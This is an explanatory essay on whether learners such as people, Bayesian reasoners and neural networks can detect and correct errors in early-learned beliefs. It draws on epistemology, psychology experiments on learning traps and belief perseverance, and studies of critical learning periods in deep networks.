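# Can a learning system detect a flaw in its own foundational learned beliefs?

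## What counts as a foundational belief, a flaw and a detection

A foundational belief is a learned belief on which many of a learner's other beliefs, or its ways of judging evidence, depend. For example, a physician learns during her training which symptoms go together, and she uses that knowledge to interpret each new patient's symptoms. If part of it is wrong, the error can affect both her diagnoses and how she checks them, since she may mistake a patient who fails to recover for an odd case of the disease she expected. Philosophers have long treated this difficulty as a question about what justifies knowledge, and statisticians know it as the problem of fitting a model that cannot represent the process that produced the data. It now matters in practice to people who train neural networks, because how these networks learn from new data also depends on their earlier training.

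### Three kinds of learner

People, the familiar example of a learning system, get beliefs from perception, from what others tell them and from inference, and they often forget where a given belief came from. A person can hold two contradictory beliefs for years without ever considering them together.

The Bayesian reasoner is an idealisation from probability theory. It gives a probability to every hypothesis it can represent, and the set of those hypotheses is its hypothesis space. Its probability for a hypothesis before a piece of evidence is the prior; its probability afterwards is the posterior. Bayes's rule connects the two:

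P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

The posterior probability of a hypothesis is its prior probability multiplied by the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by the average probability of the evidence across all the hypotheses, weighted by their priors.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Where Recursive Justification Hits Bottom* (2008) uses an urn to show how much a prediction can depend on the prior, even when two reasoners see the same draws and make no arithmetic mistakes. Someone draws nine balls, three red and six white, and each reasoner estimates the chance that the next one is red. One believes that the urn-maker picked a number between 0 and 1 at random and made it the fixed chance of red on every draw, and so should answer 4/11. The other believes that the urn began with ten red and ten white balls, and so should answer 7/11, because seven of the eleven balls left are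 red.

Suppose a reasoner is unsure which story is right and gives each a prior of 0.5. Three reds in nine draws has a probability of 0.10 under the random-number story, because every count from zero to nine is equally likely, and about 0.15 under the twenty-ball story. The posterior for the twenty-ball story is therefore (0.5 × 0.15) / (0.5 × 0.15 + 0.5 × 0.10), or 0.60. A reasoner who starts out certain of the random-number story never makes this comparison. If the urn in fact began with ten balls of each colour, that reasoner is misspecified, which means that its hypothesis space does not contain the truth. Its probabilities may then also be poorly calibrated. A reasoner is calibrated when its stated probabilities match frequencies, so that 70 percent of the things it gives a 70 percent probability happen.

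A neural network is a program whose output depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights. Engineers train it by feeding it examples, measuring how far each output falls from the desired one, and repeatedly adjusting the weights slightly to reduce the error. A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of text in a huge body of writing. Its weights contain no list of beliefs stored as sentences. Saying that it has a belief is a claim about its behaviour, roughly that its answers and further inferences fit that belief across many wordings and tasks. Whether this disposition deserves the word "belief" is disputed, but the question about flaws still applies, because the disposition can be wrong and other outputs can depend on it.

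### Early beliefs and beliefs that carry weight

People call a belief foundational because the learner acquired it early, because many other beliefs depend on it, or because the learner uses it to judge evidence. These properties often occur together, but not always.

A four-year-old may believe that whales are fish. She formed this belief early, but very little else she believes depends on it. When a teacher corrects her a few years later, she changes her mind about whales, and perhaps about gills, but her other beliefs stay the same.

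Suppose a woman takes up genealogy at fifty and concludes that a Thomas Hale, baptised in 1741, was her ancestor. She then traces his parents, their parents and several hundred cousins. She formed this belief late in life and a whole family tree depends on it, but it doesn't guide how she reads documents. Her trust in a printed index to the parish registers does guide how she reads them, even though she may have bought the index last month and drawn only two or three conclusions from it. Whenever two records disagree, she goes with the index.

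The beliefs about Thomas Hale and the index are both foundational, and the belief about whales is not. Other beliefs have had more time to become dependent on early ones, which is probably why people so easily use "foundational" to mean both "early" and "important". Whether the order of learning does lasting harm by itself is a separate question that has to be tested by experiment.

### Four kinds of flaw

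The genealogist can go wrong in several ways, some harder to find than others. The simplest is false content. She believes Thomas Hale was her ancestor, but he died as an infant. Every cousin she found through him is therefore also a mistake. This is called inheritance, where an error in an earlier belief passes to the conclusions that rely on it.

She may instead have a bad rule of inference, such as assuming that two records with the same name in the same parish refer to the same man. Such a rule keeps producing new errors after she has corrected the old ones. Some bad rules even gain support from their own failures. Yudkowsky imagines minds that assume that the more often something happens, the less likely it is to happen again. If asked why they keep using a method that has never worked, they can answer that its past failures make it more likely to succeed next time.

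Misplaced trust in a source is a different defect. If the compiler of the index invented entries to fill gaps, the genealogist may reason well and still reach false conclusions wherever she relies on the index.

Last, she may be missing a possibility. Suppose it has never occurred to her that a clerk might enter a child under a stepfather's surname. She holds no false belief about stepfathers, so no record can contradict one. When a family's records don't fit together, she will explain the mismatch with the possibilities she does know.

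### From noticing to repair

Finding and fixing such a flaw takes four steps, and a learner can manage one without the next. Detection is noticing that something is wrong, without necessarily knowing what. Localisation is tracing the problem to the belief that causes it. Recognition is judging that belief to be mistaken, rather than blaming the evidence or something else. Correction is replacing the belief and repairing what the learner built on it.

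These distinctions refine a scheme that the computer scientists Anderson and Perlis proposed in *Logic, Self-awareness and Self-improvement* (2005). They suggested giving a program a "metacognitive loop", a component that monitors the rest of the program to notice an anomaly, assess it and guide a response to it. Noticing corresponds to detection, assessing to localisation and recognition, and guiding to correction.

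The loop compares expectations with observations. In one illustration, a person waits in a restaurant for a friend who is due at noon. At noon, a rule turns the expectation into an assertion that the friend is there. Perception supplies the opposite assertion, and another rule flags the contradiction. The loop then looks for the anomaly in a list of known types and takes a remedy from a second list, such as a telephone call for a missed appointment. If nothing matches, it asks for help, resorts to trial and error, or gives up.

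Anderson and Perlis also report an experiment in which a system detected a flaw but hardly tried to locate it. They put a reinforcement learner, a program that learns by trial and error which actions bring reward, into an eight-by-eight grid with rewards in two corners. After 10,000 actions they abruptly changed the rewards. The larger the change, the worse ordinary learners did. A version with a crude loop discarded everything it had learned and started again once its expectations had failed three times. It beat the ordinary learner when the change was large. It didn't need to find out which part of its policy was at fault, but it had to relearn what had still been sound. A more discriminating version, which chose between doing nothing, making a small adjustment and relearning everything, did best overall, although it lagged somewhat after medium-sized changes.

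Localisation can also succeed when recognition fails. Suppose the genealogist finds a burial entry for Thomas Hale, aged two. She sees that the entry and her belief about her ancestor cannot both be right, so she knows which belief is in question, but she decides that the clerk must have written down the wrong child.

Anderson and Perlis describe an imaginary robot, MarSciE, that recognizes a flaw but corrects it incompletely. The robot sorts rocks on Mars. At a desert test site on Earth, it classified more than 90 percent of its samples correctly, but on Mars it labels nearly everything "unknown". Without a metacognitive loop, the robot would carry on as before, but with one it notices the change and tests itself on rocks of known type. It gets all of them right, which suggests that its instruments and routines work and that the problem is its set of categories. It then groups the unknown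 samples into four new categories and sends the results to Earth. The scientists there find that one group is a rock new to science and that two of the others are the same kind of schist, so the robot needed outsiders to correct a mistake in its own repair.

MarSciE is a thought experiment, and its inventors placed it beyond the technology of 2005. The grid experiment was real, but it tested only knowledge that had become outdated. What the learner knew at step 10,000 served it well until the rewards moved. A belief that was wrong from the start may have helped form the expectations against which the loop compares events, so there may be no surprise to notice. Anderson and Perlis acknowledge that contradictions the program has not yet derived can stay hidden in it. They also leave the monitoring component outside the learning process, and call the idea of training it intriguing but beyond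 their scope. The loop therefore lets one part of a system find faults in another, but a fault in the monitor would need some other remedy.

### Whether any belief is beyond revision

If some beliefs could never be wrong, a learner could check all the others against them. An old argument for foundational beliefs is that a belief gets its support from other beliefs, which need support in turn, so the chain must go on forever, run in a circle, or stop. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Aristotle concluded that it stops at basic beliefs, which support others without needing support themselves. Foundationalists agree, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Foundationalist Theories of Epistemic Justification* defines their view as holding that some beliefs are justified or count as knowledge without depending on any other belief for that status, and that all other justified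 beliefs ultimately rest on these. Coherentists reply that every belief is justified by its relations to other beliefs. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The normative answers foundationalism and coherentism* compares these beliefs to the poles of a tepee, which hold one another up.

A foundational belief, as defined above, is not the same as a foundationalist's basic belief. Many of the genealogist's other beliefs depend on her trust in her index, but no foundationalist would call that trust basic. The general foundationalist thesis also doesn't make basic beliefs infallible, since a belief can have justification of its own and later lose it. Some coherentists give a special role to the beliefs that are hardest to dislodge. Foundationalists and coherentists disagree about where justification comes from, and neither has to hold that a learned belief is immune to correction.

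Otto Neurath, a philosopher and social scientist of the Vienna Circle, held that knowledge has no secure starting points. He compared people who improve their knowledge to sailors who must rebuild their ship on the open sea and can never take it into dry dock. They can replace some planks only while standing on others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Otto Neurath* explains that he applied this even to reports of observation, which scientists may drop when they conflict with a theory. His colleague Moritz Schlick objected that momentary affirmations such as "blue here now" are fixed points. Even if Schlick was right, such affirmations give a learner little help with its foundational beliefs. Schlick conceded that scientific statements cannot be derived from them, and any certainty they have lasts only for the moment, whereas a learner stores a foundational belief and keeps using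 it.

The philosopher Quine (1951), in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism*, argued more generally that no statement is safe from revision. He pictured all of a person's beliefs as a single fabric that touches experience only at its edges. An observation that clashes with the fabric shows that something has to change, but it does not determine what. One can give up a belief near the edge, such as the belief that there are brick houses on Elm Street, or keep it by pleading hallucination. In principle one can even revise a law of logic, and Quine mentions a proposal to do so in order to simplify quantum mechanics.

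The same freedom lets a learner keep any belief if it makes large enough changes elsewhere. Quine thought that people choose partly out of conservatism, preferring the revision that disturbs their other beliefs least. This preference is usually sensible, but it makes a flawed foundational belief harder to correct, because giving up that belief disturbs a great deal, while blaming an eighteenth-century clerk disturbs almost nothing. Quine was also describing the revisions that logic and experience permit, and a particular learner may be unable to make some of them. For example, a Bayesian reasoner that gives a hypothesis a prior probability of zero cannot raise that probability by Bayes's rule, since zero multiplied by anything is still zero.

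### A lens that sees its own flaws

*The Lens That Sees Its Flaws* (Yudkowsky, 2007) takes an optimistic view of what a mind can do in this position. Yudkowsky writes that mice cannot correct for optical illusions because they do not know they have a visual system, but that humans can understand how their beliefs arise, work out which processes tend to produce true ones, and correct for the others. He describes the human brain as a flawed lens that can understand its own systematic errors and apply "second-order corrections" to them, which makes it far more powerful, though not perfect.

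Yudkowsky's main example is a man in an internet chatroom who expected no nuclear war for a hundred years because none of the parties was interested at the moment. Yudkowsky asked why he extended this to a century, and the man answered, "Pure hope". Hope would have produced the same forecast whether or not a war was coming, so anyone who notices that the forecast rests on hope can discount it. The example supports the claim that people can sometimes identify what distorts their thinking, though the man might not have done so if Yudkowsky hadn't asked.

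A reader commenting under the essay suggested that the lens may see only parts of itself, and only some of its flaws. *On the limits of self reflection* (2026), a web forum reply by an internal auditor at a large bank, argues that people have some traits that everyone else can see but that they can't discover through self-reflection. The reply gives everyday examples, such as a person not noticing their own impatience, but no data. A deeper worry is that a mind has to use itself to understand its own errors, so those errors may distort what it understands.

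Yudkowsky took up this worry in 2008 and accepted its premise. He wrote that he examines his own reasoning with his present brain because he has nothing else to use. But he denied that this exempts any assumption from scrutiny, since one can rely on an assumption and still question it with everything one has. He pointed out that people who lose their religious faith notice, while still believing, that their prayers go unanswered or that the doctrine fails by its own standards, without first moving to a neutral standpoint.

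Yet the minds in his other example, which expect whatever has happened often to stop happening, could question themselves just as hard and end up reassured. Yudkowsky answers that natural selection would have eliminated brains so badly suited to reasoning. That may well be true of inborn faults that large, but it does not cover beliefs a person learns during their lifetime, and it relies on knowledge of evolution that the same brain acquired. He grants that the justification is circular and thinks common sense can distinguish such circles from vicious ones. Critics call arguments of this type epistemically circular, meaning that they rely on a source of belief to argue that the same source is reliable. Whether such arguments can give a learner any real assurance remains disputed.

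## How later beliefs inherit an early error

An early error can spread to later beliefs because the learner reasons from it, because it changes how the learner reads new evidence, or because it changes which evidence the learner gathers. Conclusions drawn from the error are the most obvious damage, but a careful learner can often correct them. The effects on evidence are harder to correct, since the learner may misread or never gather the evidence that might expose the error.

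### An error as a premise

Suppose the genealogist is 90% sure that Thomas Hale was her ancestor, and she traces two hundred cousins through him. Even if she makes no further mistakes, she shouldn't be more than 90% sure of any of them. They all depend on the same premise, so either all two hundred are her cousins or none is, and she shouldn't conclude that about 180 are. Comparing the cousins with one another won't help her find out whether Hale was her ancestor. The Hales were a real family, so their dates and parishes may fit together perfectly even if he wasn't.

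A learner also tends to lose track of uncertainty as it builds new beliefs on earlier ones. If a conclusion depends on three independent premises, each with a probability of 0.9, the probability that all three are true is only about 0.73. A learner that treats each premise as settled before moving to the next will be more confident than that.

If she has noted which entries depend on Hale, she can remove him and everything that came through him. Computer programs called truth maintenance systems work the same way, storing each conclusion with its premises so that they can withdraw a premise and its conclusions together, but people rarely keep such records.

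### An error that decides how evidence is read

Keeping track of which beliefs depend on which also matters when a learner uses a belief to judge a source. Suppose two pilots, Ines and Paul, both believe that a channel is deep enough for their boats. Each gives this belief, H, a probability of 0.95, but it is false. Every morning a boatman measures the depth again and reports that the channel is too shallow. Neither pilot knows him, so each starts with a 0.5 probability that he is reliable, meaning that he is right 90 percent of the time. If he is unreliable, his reports are coin flips.

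After one report, both pilots lower H to 0.89 and their trust in the boatman to 0.22. The boatman is honest, but they trust him less because he contradicted a false belief they were nearly sure of.

Ines stores a probability for each of the four combinations of channel (deep or shallow) and boatman (reliable or guessing). She therefore remembers that the boatman has a 0.64 probability of being reliable if the channel is shallow, but only 0.17 if it is deep. Paul stores only two totals, 0.89 that the channel is deep and 0.22 that the boatman is reliable, and treats them as independent when the next report comes in.

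| Reports that the channel is shallow | Ines: H | Ines: trust | Paul: H | Paul: trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.89 | 0.22 | 0.89 | 0.22 |
| 2 | 0.82 | 0.17 | 0.85 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.74 | 0.23 | 0.83 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.82 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.81 | below 0.001 |

Ines soon has two serious explanations left. Either the channel is deep and the boatman is guessing, or it is shallow and he is reliable. At the start, the first explanation is nineteen times as probable as the second. A guesser reports "shallow" half the time, while a reliable boatman at a shallow channel does so 90 percent of the time. Each report of "shallow" therefore multiplies the odds of the second explanation by 0.9/0.5, or 1.8. Five such reports multiply them by about 19, making the two explanations about equally likely. After ten, she has almost given up H, and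 she trusts the boatman more than she did before his first report.

Paul can't make this comparison. He is still fairly sure that the channel is deep, so he expects a reliable boatman to report "shallow" only about a quarter of the time and a guesser to report it half the time. Each new report therefore roughly halves his trust, so the next one moves H about half as far. The steps shrink so quickly that H stays near 0.81 however many more reports he hears.

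Both pilots began with the same false belief and let it affect how they interpreted what the boatman said. Ines still corrected the error, so a learner can correct an early error even after it has influenced later beliefs. Paul couldn't because he had discarded the record of how his two beliefs depended on each other.

Paul's trap is also specific to this boatman. If a new boatman arrives whom Paul trusts at 0.5, three reports of shallow water lower his belief in H to about 0.40, and five lower it to 0.21. Paul still makes the same mistake, but he starts with a weaker belief in H, so the reports outweigh it.

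A learner with limited memory cannot always reason like Ines. Twenty yes-or-no beliefs have over a million combinations, and the number doubles with each belief added. The learner therefore has to ignore some dependences, and it may not know in advance which ones will matter.

### Whether beliefs can shut out every conflict

In his philosophy doctoral thesis, *Acceptance, Belief and Cognition*, Jarvie (2004) argues that to believe a claim is to take it as true. Raw experience, he says, means little until the mind interprets it, partly with beliefs it already has. If those beliefs rule out every interpretation that contradicts them, the person never forms a conflicting belief and so has no reason to revise the existing ones.

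Jarvie considers several ways around this. The mind might produce many interpretations and let an inspector choose among them, but the inspector would have to check them against existing beliefs, which would again decide the outcome. The mind might instead pick an interpretation at random and believe it at once. Then a cup of tea on the desk could look like tea at one moment and like hemlock mixed with beige paint at the next, which isn't what experience is like. Since people plainly do change their minds, Jarvie takes the argument as a sign that ordinary thinking relies on a weaker attitude he calls acceptance, which doesn't involve marking claims as true.

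The pilots' case suggests a simpler solution, which is that a report can count against a belief without defeating it. Both pilots interpret the boatman's reports through H, yet both lose some confidence in H after the first one.

Jarvie also imagines a scientist who gives an outcome A a probability of 0.75 and then sees something that she could interpret as A or as not-A. Her mind interprets it as A because A is more probable, and she counts this as another observation of A. If she repeats the experiment, her confidence in A rises towards 1 whatever the actual outcomes are.

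The scientist in Jarvie's example goes wrong by keeping only her verdict and discarding the evidence. Suppose another scientist keeps the evidence while trying to see which way a needle points. She starts with odds of three to one that it points left, and each blurry glimpse is twice as likely if it points right. One glimpse brings the odds to three to two, and a second, independent glimpse brings them to three to four, so she now thinks the needle more likely points right. Jarvie's scientist would have recorded "left" both times. Jarvie replies that the early stages of perception can't favour one interpretation because they fit all the competing ones, but evidence can fit several interpretations and still fit one of them better.

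His argument therefore holds for a learner that is completely certain, or one that replaces what it saw with what it concluded. Whether human perception ever does the second is an empirical question.

### Trapped priors

The psychiatrist and writer Scott Alexander thinks that an early error carries over into later beliefs. His essay *Trapped priors as a basic problem of rationality* (2021), on the blog Astral Codex Ten, starts from the idea that the brain combines raw sensation with expectation, and that people notice only the result. For instance, many people who drink white wine dyed red say it tastes like red wine.

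Alexander's main example is a person with a severe fear of dogs who is locked in a room with a calm Rottweiler for an hour. The dog wags its tail, but the person expects dogs to be terrifying and so is terrified the whole time. If the brain learns from the person's fear rather than from the dog's behavior, the fear grows. Alexander calls the expectation a trapped prior because even harmless encounters with dogs strengthen it. He thinks gradual exposure, beginning with pictures or a caged puppy, works because the patient can experience these as safe. His claim that the older method of starting with the Rottweiler failed is too sweeping. Therapists have successfully treated specific phobias in a single session of a few hours, though they usually build up to the frightening part.

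On this account, strong emotion makes a trap more likely, but Alexander says a purely intellectual process that is "just a little off" could also produce one. He doesn't specify the fault, but the example of the pilots suggests one possibility. Suppose Paul hears from two new boatmen on the same morning, one reporting deep water and the other shallow, and he trusts each at 0.5. Their reports should cancel out and leave his confidence in H at 0.95. But suppose he first uses H to grade the boatmen, giving 0.63 to the one who agrees with him and 0.22 to the other, and then uses these grades to weigh their reports about H. His confidence rises to about 0.98 even though the evidence was balanced, because he has used H twice.

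Astral Codex Ten describes a similar experiment from 1979. Supporters and opponents of capital punishment each read two studies, one for each side. The researchers had made the studies about equally good and varied which conclusion went with which method. Participants rated each study's methods on a scale from −8 to 8. Supporters gave the study that favoured capital punishment about +2 and the other about −2, and opponents did roughly the reverse. Afterwards both groups said they were more certain than before.

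Paul's double counting would explain that result, but it wouldn't explain a belief that grows stronger on contrary evidence alone. If both boatmen reported shallow water, Paul would lose some confidence even while double counting. A fear that grows with every friendly dog would require the more serious fault in Jarvie's scientist, where the verdict replaces the evidence. Beliefs seem rarely to grow stronger this way, at least in politics. Wood and Porter (2019), in *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, tested factual corrections on 52 issues with more than 10,000 people and found no correction that reliably pushed people further towards the false claim. Alexander himself doubts that a prior ever passes a point of no return. He writes that it is more probably trapped relative to the evidence an ordinary person is likely to meet.

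### Learning from feedback of unknown quality

A machine that learns from rewards or labels faces the pilots' problem whenever some of that feedback is wrong and nothing marks which parts. *Learning to Trust Experience* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) considers learners whose actions also affect what feedback they get next. It argues that in some of these situations, a learner guided only by its immediate success can settle on a false picture of the world, perform well, and be unable to discover the mistake unless someone outside tells it which feedback was reliable.

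As a remedy, Zhang and colleagues multiply each adjustment of the learner's weights by its trust in that experience, a number between 0 and 1, so an experience with a trust of 0.1 has a tenth of its usual effect. The system estimates trust from its own recent learning: how much its choices have drifted, how consistently it prefers the same action, and how much its uncertainty fluctuates. It revises trust more slowly than it revises everything else, so one odd result has little effect on trust.

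They tested this on a simulated running robot, replacing some of its rewards with false ones. At a 30 percent corruption rate, the average score rose from 805 to 854, a small gain given how much the runs varied, but the worst run improved from 383 to 634. When the corruption occurred only in certain situations, the average rose from 1,054 to 1,914. In other tests, unlike Paul's trust in the boatman, trust fell during a period of misleading rewards, levelled off above zero, and recovered once the rewards became accurate.

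However, the method measures whether learning is steady, and a learner can steadily learn something false. If it has already settled on a mistake, accurate feedback may make its learning less steady. Zhang and colleagues limit their claims to the settings they tested and accept that a clever adversary might leave no trace in the learning process.

Zhang and colleagues also trained a small network to sort inputs into ten classes. For the first 6,000 of 20,000 steps, they labelled every 3 as an 8 and every 5 as a 6, then switched to correct labels. The network recovered to about 98 percent accuracy, but its entropy, a measure of how evenly it spreads its probabilities over the possible answers, had dropped during the mislabelled phase and stayed low. They infer that the early labels left the network "locked in".

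The entropy figures give only weak support for this, because a network that saw correct labels from the start would also become more confident, and its entropy would fall too. Entropy helped distinguish steps in the bad phase from later ones, with a score of 0.81 where 0.5 is chance, but the bad phase was also the beginning of training, when any network behaves differently. The accuracy figure is still informative, because it shows that the network stopped classifying threes as eights without needing to recognize that its early labels were wrong.

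### An error that decides which evidence is gathered

Ines and Paul heard from the boatman every morning whether they believed him or not, but a learner often gets evidence only about the options it chooses. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, call one consequence the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on any stove lid again, even a cold one.

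Suppose a restaurant serves a good meal on seven visits out of ten. Three in ten new customers have a bad first meal, and if they never return, they go on believing the restaurant is bad. Now suppose another restaurant serves a bad meal on seven visits out of ten. Three in ten new customers have a good first meal there, but they come back and find out that the food is usually bad. People correct the belief that something is better than it is because they keep trying it, but they don't correct the belief that it is worse if they stop trying it.

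The bias is strongest against risky and unfamiliar options, as Denrell and March show, so a learner may look as if it dislikes risk when it is only repeating what has worked. Learning more slowly reduces the bias but prolongs bad choices. A customer who gives up only after two bad meals in a row has a 9 percent chance of abandoning the good restaurant by the second visit, instead of 30 percent after the first, but she will also eat at the bad one at least twice. Denrell's *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* extends the result to learners who choose the option they think is worse less often but don't avoid it entirely.

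Frequent rewards can also keep people from correcting a false belief. *The road not taken* describes an experiment in which Harris and colleagues asked people to choose repeatedly between two identical options. At first the researchers showed one option more often, which gave people the false impression that the options differed. When both options gave a reward 25 percent of the time, people tried each about equally and lost this impression, but when the rate was 75 percent, they tended to settle on a favourite early and kept the false impression to the end.

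In *The limits of learning*, Rich and Gureckis (2018) define a "learning trap" as a stable false belief that survives extensive experience, and describe one that arises from paying attention to too few features. In their task, people decide whether to approach different kinds of cartoon bee. Approaching a friendly bee earns points, and approaching a dangerous one loses more. A bee is dangerous only if it has a certain pair of features, for example two legs and single wings. Someone who loses points on a few such bees may conclude that every two-legged bee is dangerous and avoid them all. She then stops losing points, but never discovers that two-legged bees with double wings are friendly. Most people who saw the outcome for every bee learned the full rule, but fewer than a quarter did when they saw outcomes only for the bees they approached. The trap also survived several changes to the task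 that Rich and Gureckis had expected to weaken it.

In an earlier experiment, reported in *The Attentional Learning Trap and How to Avoid It*, Rich and Gureckis (2015) showed 101 people sixteen varieties of bee, four times each. Approaching a friendly bee earned two cents, and approaching a dangerous one lost ten. In a final test without feedback, people who had seen every outcome chose correctly 81.5 percent of the time, against 71.5 percent for those who had seen outcomes only when they approached. The second group's choices also fitted a rule about a single feature more closely (83 percent against 74), so their lower accuracy wasn't just due to more guessing. However, the groups' average earnings did not differ significantly, partly because a few people who saw every outcome kept approaching dangerous bees.

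Computer simulations in the same work help explain the trap. A simulated learner fell into it when it saw outcomes only for the bees it approached, but not when it received the same amount of feedback about randomly chosen bees. The amount of feedback was sufficient in both cases, but in the first, the learner's own choices excluded the feedback it needed.

In *Learning traps lead to change blindness in dynamic environments*, Lee, Li and colleagues (2023) then tested whether trapped people would notice if the environment changed. They recruited 214 adults for a simpler version of the task with eight bees. After 64 trials, they secretly changed which pair of features was dangerous, then ran another 96 trials. Among those who saw outcomes only when they approached, 21 were using a one-feature rule that kept them away from all the bees affected by the change. None of the 21 noticed the change,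 and 19 still used the same rule at the end. In a second experiment, the researchers led people to expect a change, but this didn't help.

People who had learned the full rule did much better, and 69 percent noticed the change. So did 67 percent of those whose one-feature rule happened to lead them to the affected bees. Most of this second group dropped their old rule but never found the new one, so they detected a flaw without correcting it.

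Exploring more is an obvious remedy, and children seem to do it without instruction. In Liquin and Gopnik's *Children are more exploratory and learn more than adults* (2022), preschoolers and young schoolchildren explored more than adults in a task with a similar trap, and learned its true structure better. The adults' behavior was reasonable, since exploring can mean giving up rewards, and someone who thinks she already knows the rule has little reason to do that.

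### Conclusions that outlive their grounds

A learner sometimes finds out that a belief had no basis. When this happens to people, they often keep the conclusions they drew from it.

Ross, Lepper and Hubbard (1975), in *Perseverance in Self-Perception and Social Perception*, asked students to tell real suicide notes from fake ones. The experimenters told some students that they had got 24 out of 25 right and others that they had got only 10. They then explained that they had made up the scores and assigned them at random. Students with high scores still rated their ability higher than students with low scores rated theirs. Observers who had watched both the test and the explanation made the same mistake about the students.

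One likely reason is that people explain a result to themselves as soon as they hear it. A student with a low score may remember that she often misjudges her friends, and she still has that memory after the experimenters retract the score. The effect mostly disappeared when the experimenters also described how such impressions persist. McFarland, Cheam and Buehler (2007) replicated the original finding, but the impression disappeared when they told people that both the test and the score were worthless. The usual debriefing, which retracts only the score, may therefore have left people thinking that they had taken a meaningful test and didn't know their real result. That would justify uncertainty about their ability, but not a difference between groups whose scores were random.

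In *Sources of the Continued Influence Effect*, Johnson and Seifert (1994) found something similar with a story about a warehouse fire. Early on, readers learned that a closet near where the fire started held paint and gas cylinders. A later message said the closet had been empty. Most readers could recall the correction, but when asked what caused the explosions or the thick smoke, many still mentioned the paint and gas.

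Readers seem to use the withdrawn claim about the paint and gas in new reasoning, perhaps because they can't explain the fire without it. Paul's problem, a lost record of what depends on what, would explain only why they kept conclusions they had drawn before the correction. If that were the whole cause, an immediate correction should work better than a late one, because it gives readers less time to draw conclusions, but Johnson and Seifert found that it worked no better. Readers also mentioned the paint and gas much less when the correction came with another cause, such as evidence of arson.

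Later researchers have confirmed that corrections reduce the effect of a false claim without eliminating it, but they disagree about how much remains. Chan and colleagues (2017), in *Debunking*, combined 52 samples and found a large effect of correction but also a large remaining effect of the false claim. Walter and Tukachinsky (2020) combined 32 studies with 6,527 participants and found a very small remaining effect, a correlation of about 0.05. The two analyses covered different sets of studies, so the average remaining effect probably depends a good deal on what researchers ask people to believe and how they measure it.

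People also differ in how much they use corrections. *Updating false beliefs* (2023) attributes part of the resistance to correction to the attention and working memory needed to fit a correction into existing memories. Walter and Tukachinsky found that corrections were less effective when people had heard the false claim several times or from a credible source, and more effective when they came from the same source as the original claim.

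## Why early training leaves lasting marks on neural networks

Every training example adjusts the same weights in a neural network, and nothing records which example moved which weight. The network therefore can't withdraw a false premise together with the conclusions drawn from it, as a truth maintenance system can. Early examples can affect the network long afterwards, mainly by making it worse at learning from later ones.

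For a Bayesian reasoner, the order of the evidence makes no difference. Bayes's rule multiplies probabilities, and the product is the same in any order. Training a network works differently. For each batch of examples, the training program computes the gradient, which gives the direction in which a small change to the weights would increase the error fastest. It then moves the weights a small step the opposite way:

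new weights = old weights − learning rate × gradient

The gradient depends on the current weights, which depend on everything the network has already seen. The same photograph can therefore change a network differently on the first day of training than on the tenth. The difference often fades with further training, but sometimes it lasts.

### Networks that first saw blurred pictures

If surgeons remove a child's cataract too late, the affected eye may never regain normal sight. Biologists call the time when such a defect does permanent harm a critical period, and they usually explain it by chemical changes in the brain. In *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017) looked for critical periods in neural networks, which have no such chemistry.

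"Critical Learning Periods in Deep Neural Networks" reports experiments on a network trained to sort small colour photographs into ten classes. The network first trained on blurred pictures, made by shrinking each one from 32 by 32 pixels to 8 by 8 and enlarging it again. It then trained on sharp pictures for 160 epochs, or passes through the training set, the same number as a comparison network that never saw a blurred picture. If the blur lasted longer than the first 40 to 60 epochs, the network ended up much less accurate than the comparison network, with up to three times the error. In another experiment, the blur lasted just 40 epochs but began at different times. It did most harm when it began around epoch 30, while accuracy would normally be rising fast, and little or none when it began late.

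Other defects did less damage. Networks that first saw every picture upside down, or learned the ten labels in a scrambled order, caught up soon after the defect was removed. Training on pure noise instead of pictures did lasting harm, but less than blur. Achille and colleagues suggest that a network learns nothing about pictures from noise, but learns from blur that pictures have no fine detail.

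Of these, scrambled labels are the closest to false content, since the network learns to call a cat a truck, and they were easy to correct. Blur is closer to the genealogist's missing possibility, because the network learned few wrong names but never developed the means to detect fine detail.

To see what had changed inside, Achille and colleagues used Fisher information, which measures how much a network's output probabilities change when its weights change slightly. They summed it over all the weights:

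total Fisher information = average of ‖∇ log p(y | x)‖²

Here x is a picture, y is a label drawn from the network's own output probabilities, and ∇ is the gradient with respect to the weights. The total rose quickly early in training and then fell, even though accuracy kept improving slightly. It peaked at about the time when blur did the most harm. In a normal network, most of the total was in the middle layers. In a network that saw blurred pictures for 100 epochs, more of it was in the top layers, and the middle layers stayed underdeveloped after the pictures became sharp. This fits the idea that the network had settled into an organisation it couldn't change, but a match in timing doesn't prove that this caused the harm.

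Achille and colleagues wrote that no amount of further training could undo the damage, but the learning rate complicates this claim. In their main experiment, the rate shrank by 3 percent every epoch, so a network trained on blurred pictures for 60 epochs began training on sharp ones at only 16 percent of the original rate. They also found a critical period with a constant learning rate, but that rate was a fiftieth of the main experiment's starting rate.

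Pawlak (2025), in *On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks*, reproduced the effect, then reset the learning rate to its starting value when training on sharp images began. This nearly closed the gap. Much of the harm had apparently lasted because the later weight updates were too small to undo it.

The remedy worked less well when Pawlak corrupted the pictures in only some of the ten classes. Overall accuracy could stay high while the network kept confusing the affected classes with others, so an engineer who watches only that number could easily miss the problem.

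### The same effect without faulty units

Most networks contain units that can get stuck at zero and stop learning, and this fault alone might explain critical periods. Kleinman, Achille and Soatto (2023) tested this in *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks*, using linear networks, which have no such units because each layer only multiplies its inputs by weights and adds the results.

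One of their networks had two parallel paths, like two eyes. Suppose a tiny version has to learn to multiply by 10. Each path multiplies its input by two weights in turn, and the network adds the two results. If all four weights start at 0.1, the paths learn at the same speed, and each ends up multiplying by 5. But if an engineer freezes one path at the start, it keeps multiplying by 0.01, and the other learns to multiply by 9.99. When the engineer later unfreezes the first path, the total is already right, so the error is zero and training doesn't change that path's weights. Freezing the path after both have reached 5 has no effect.

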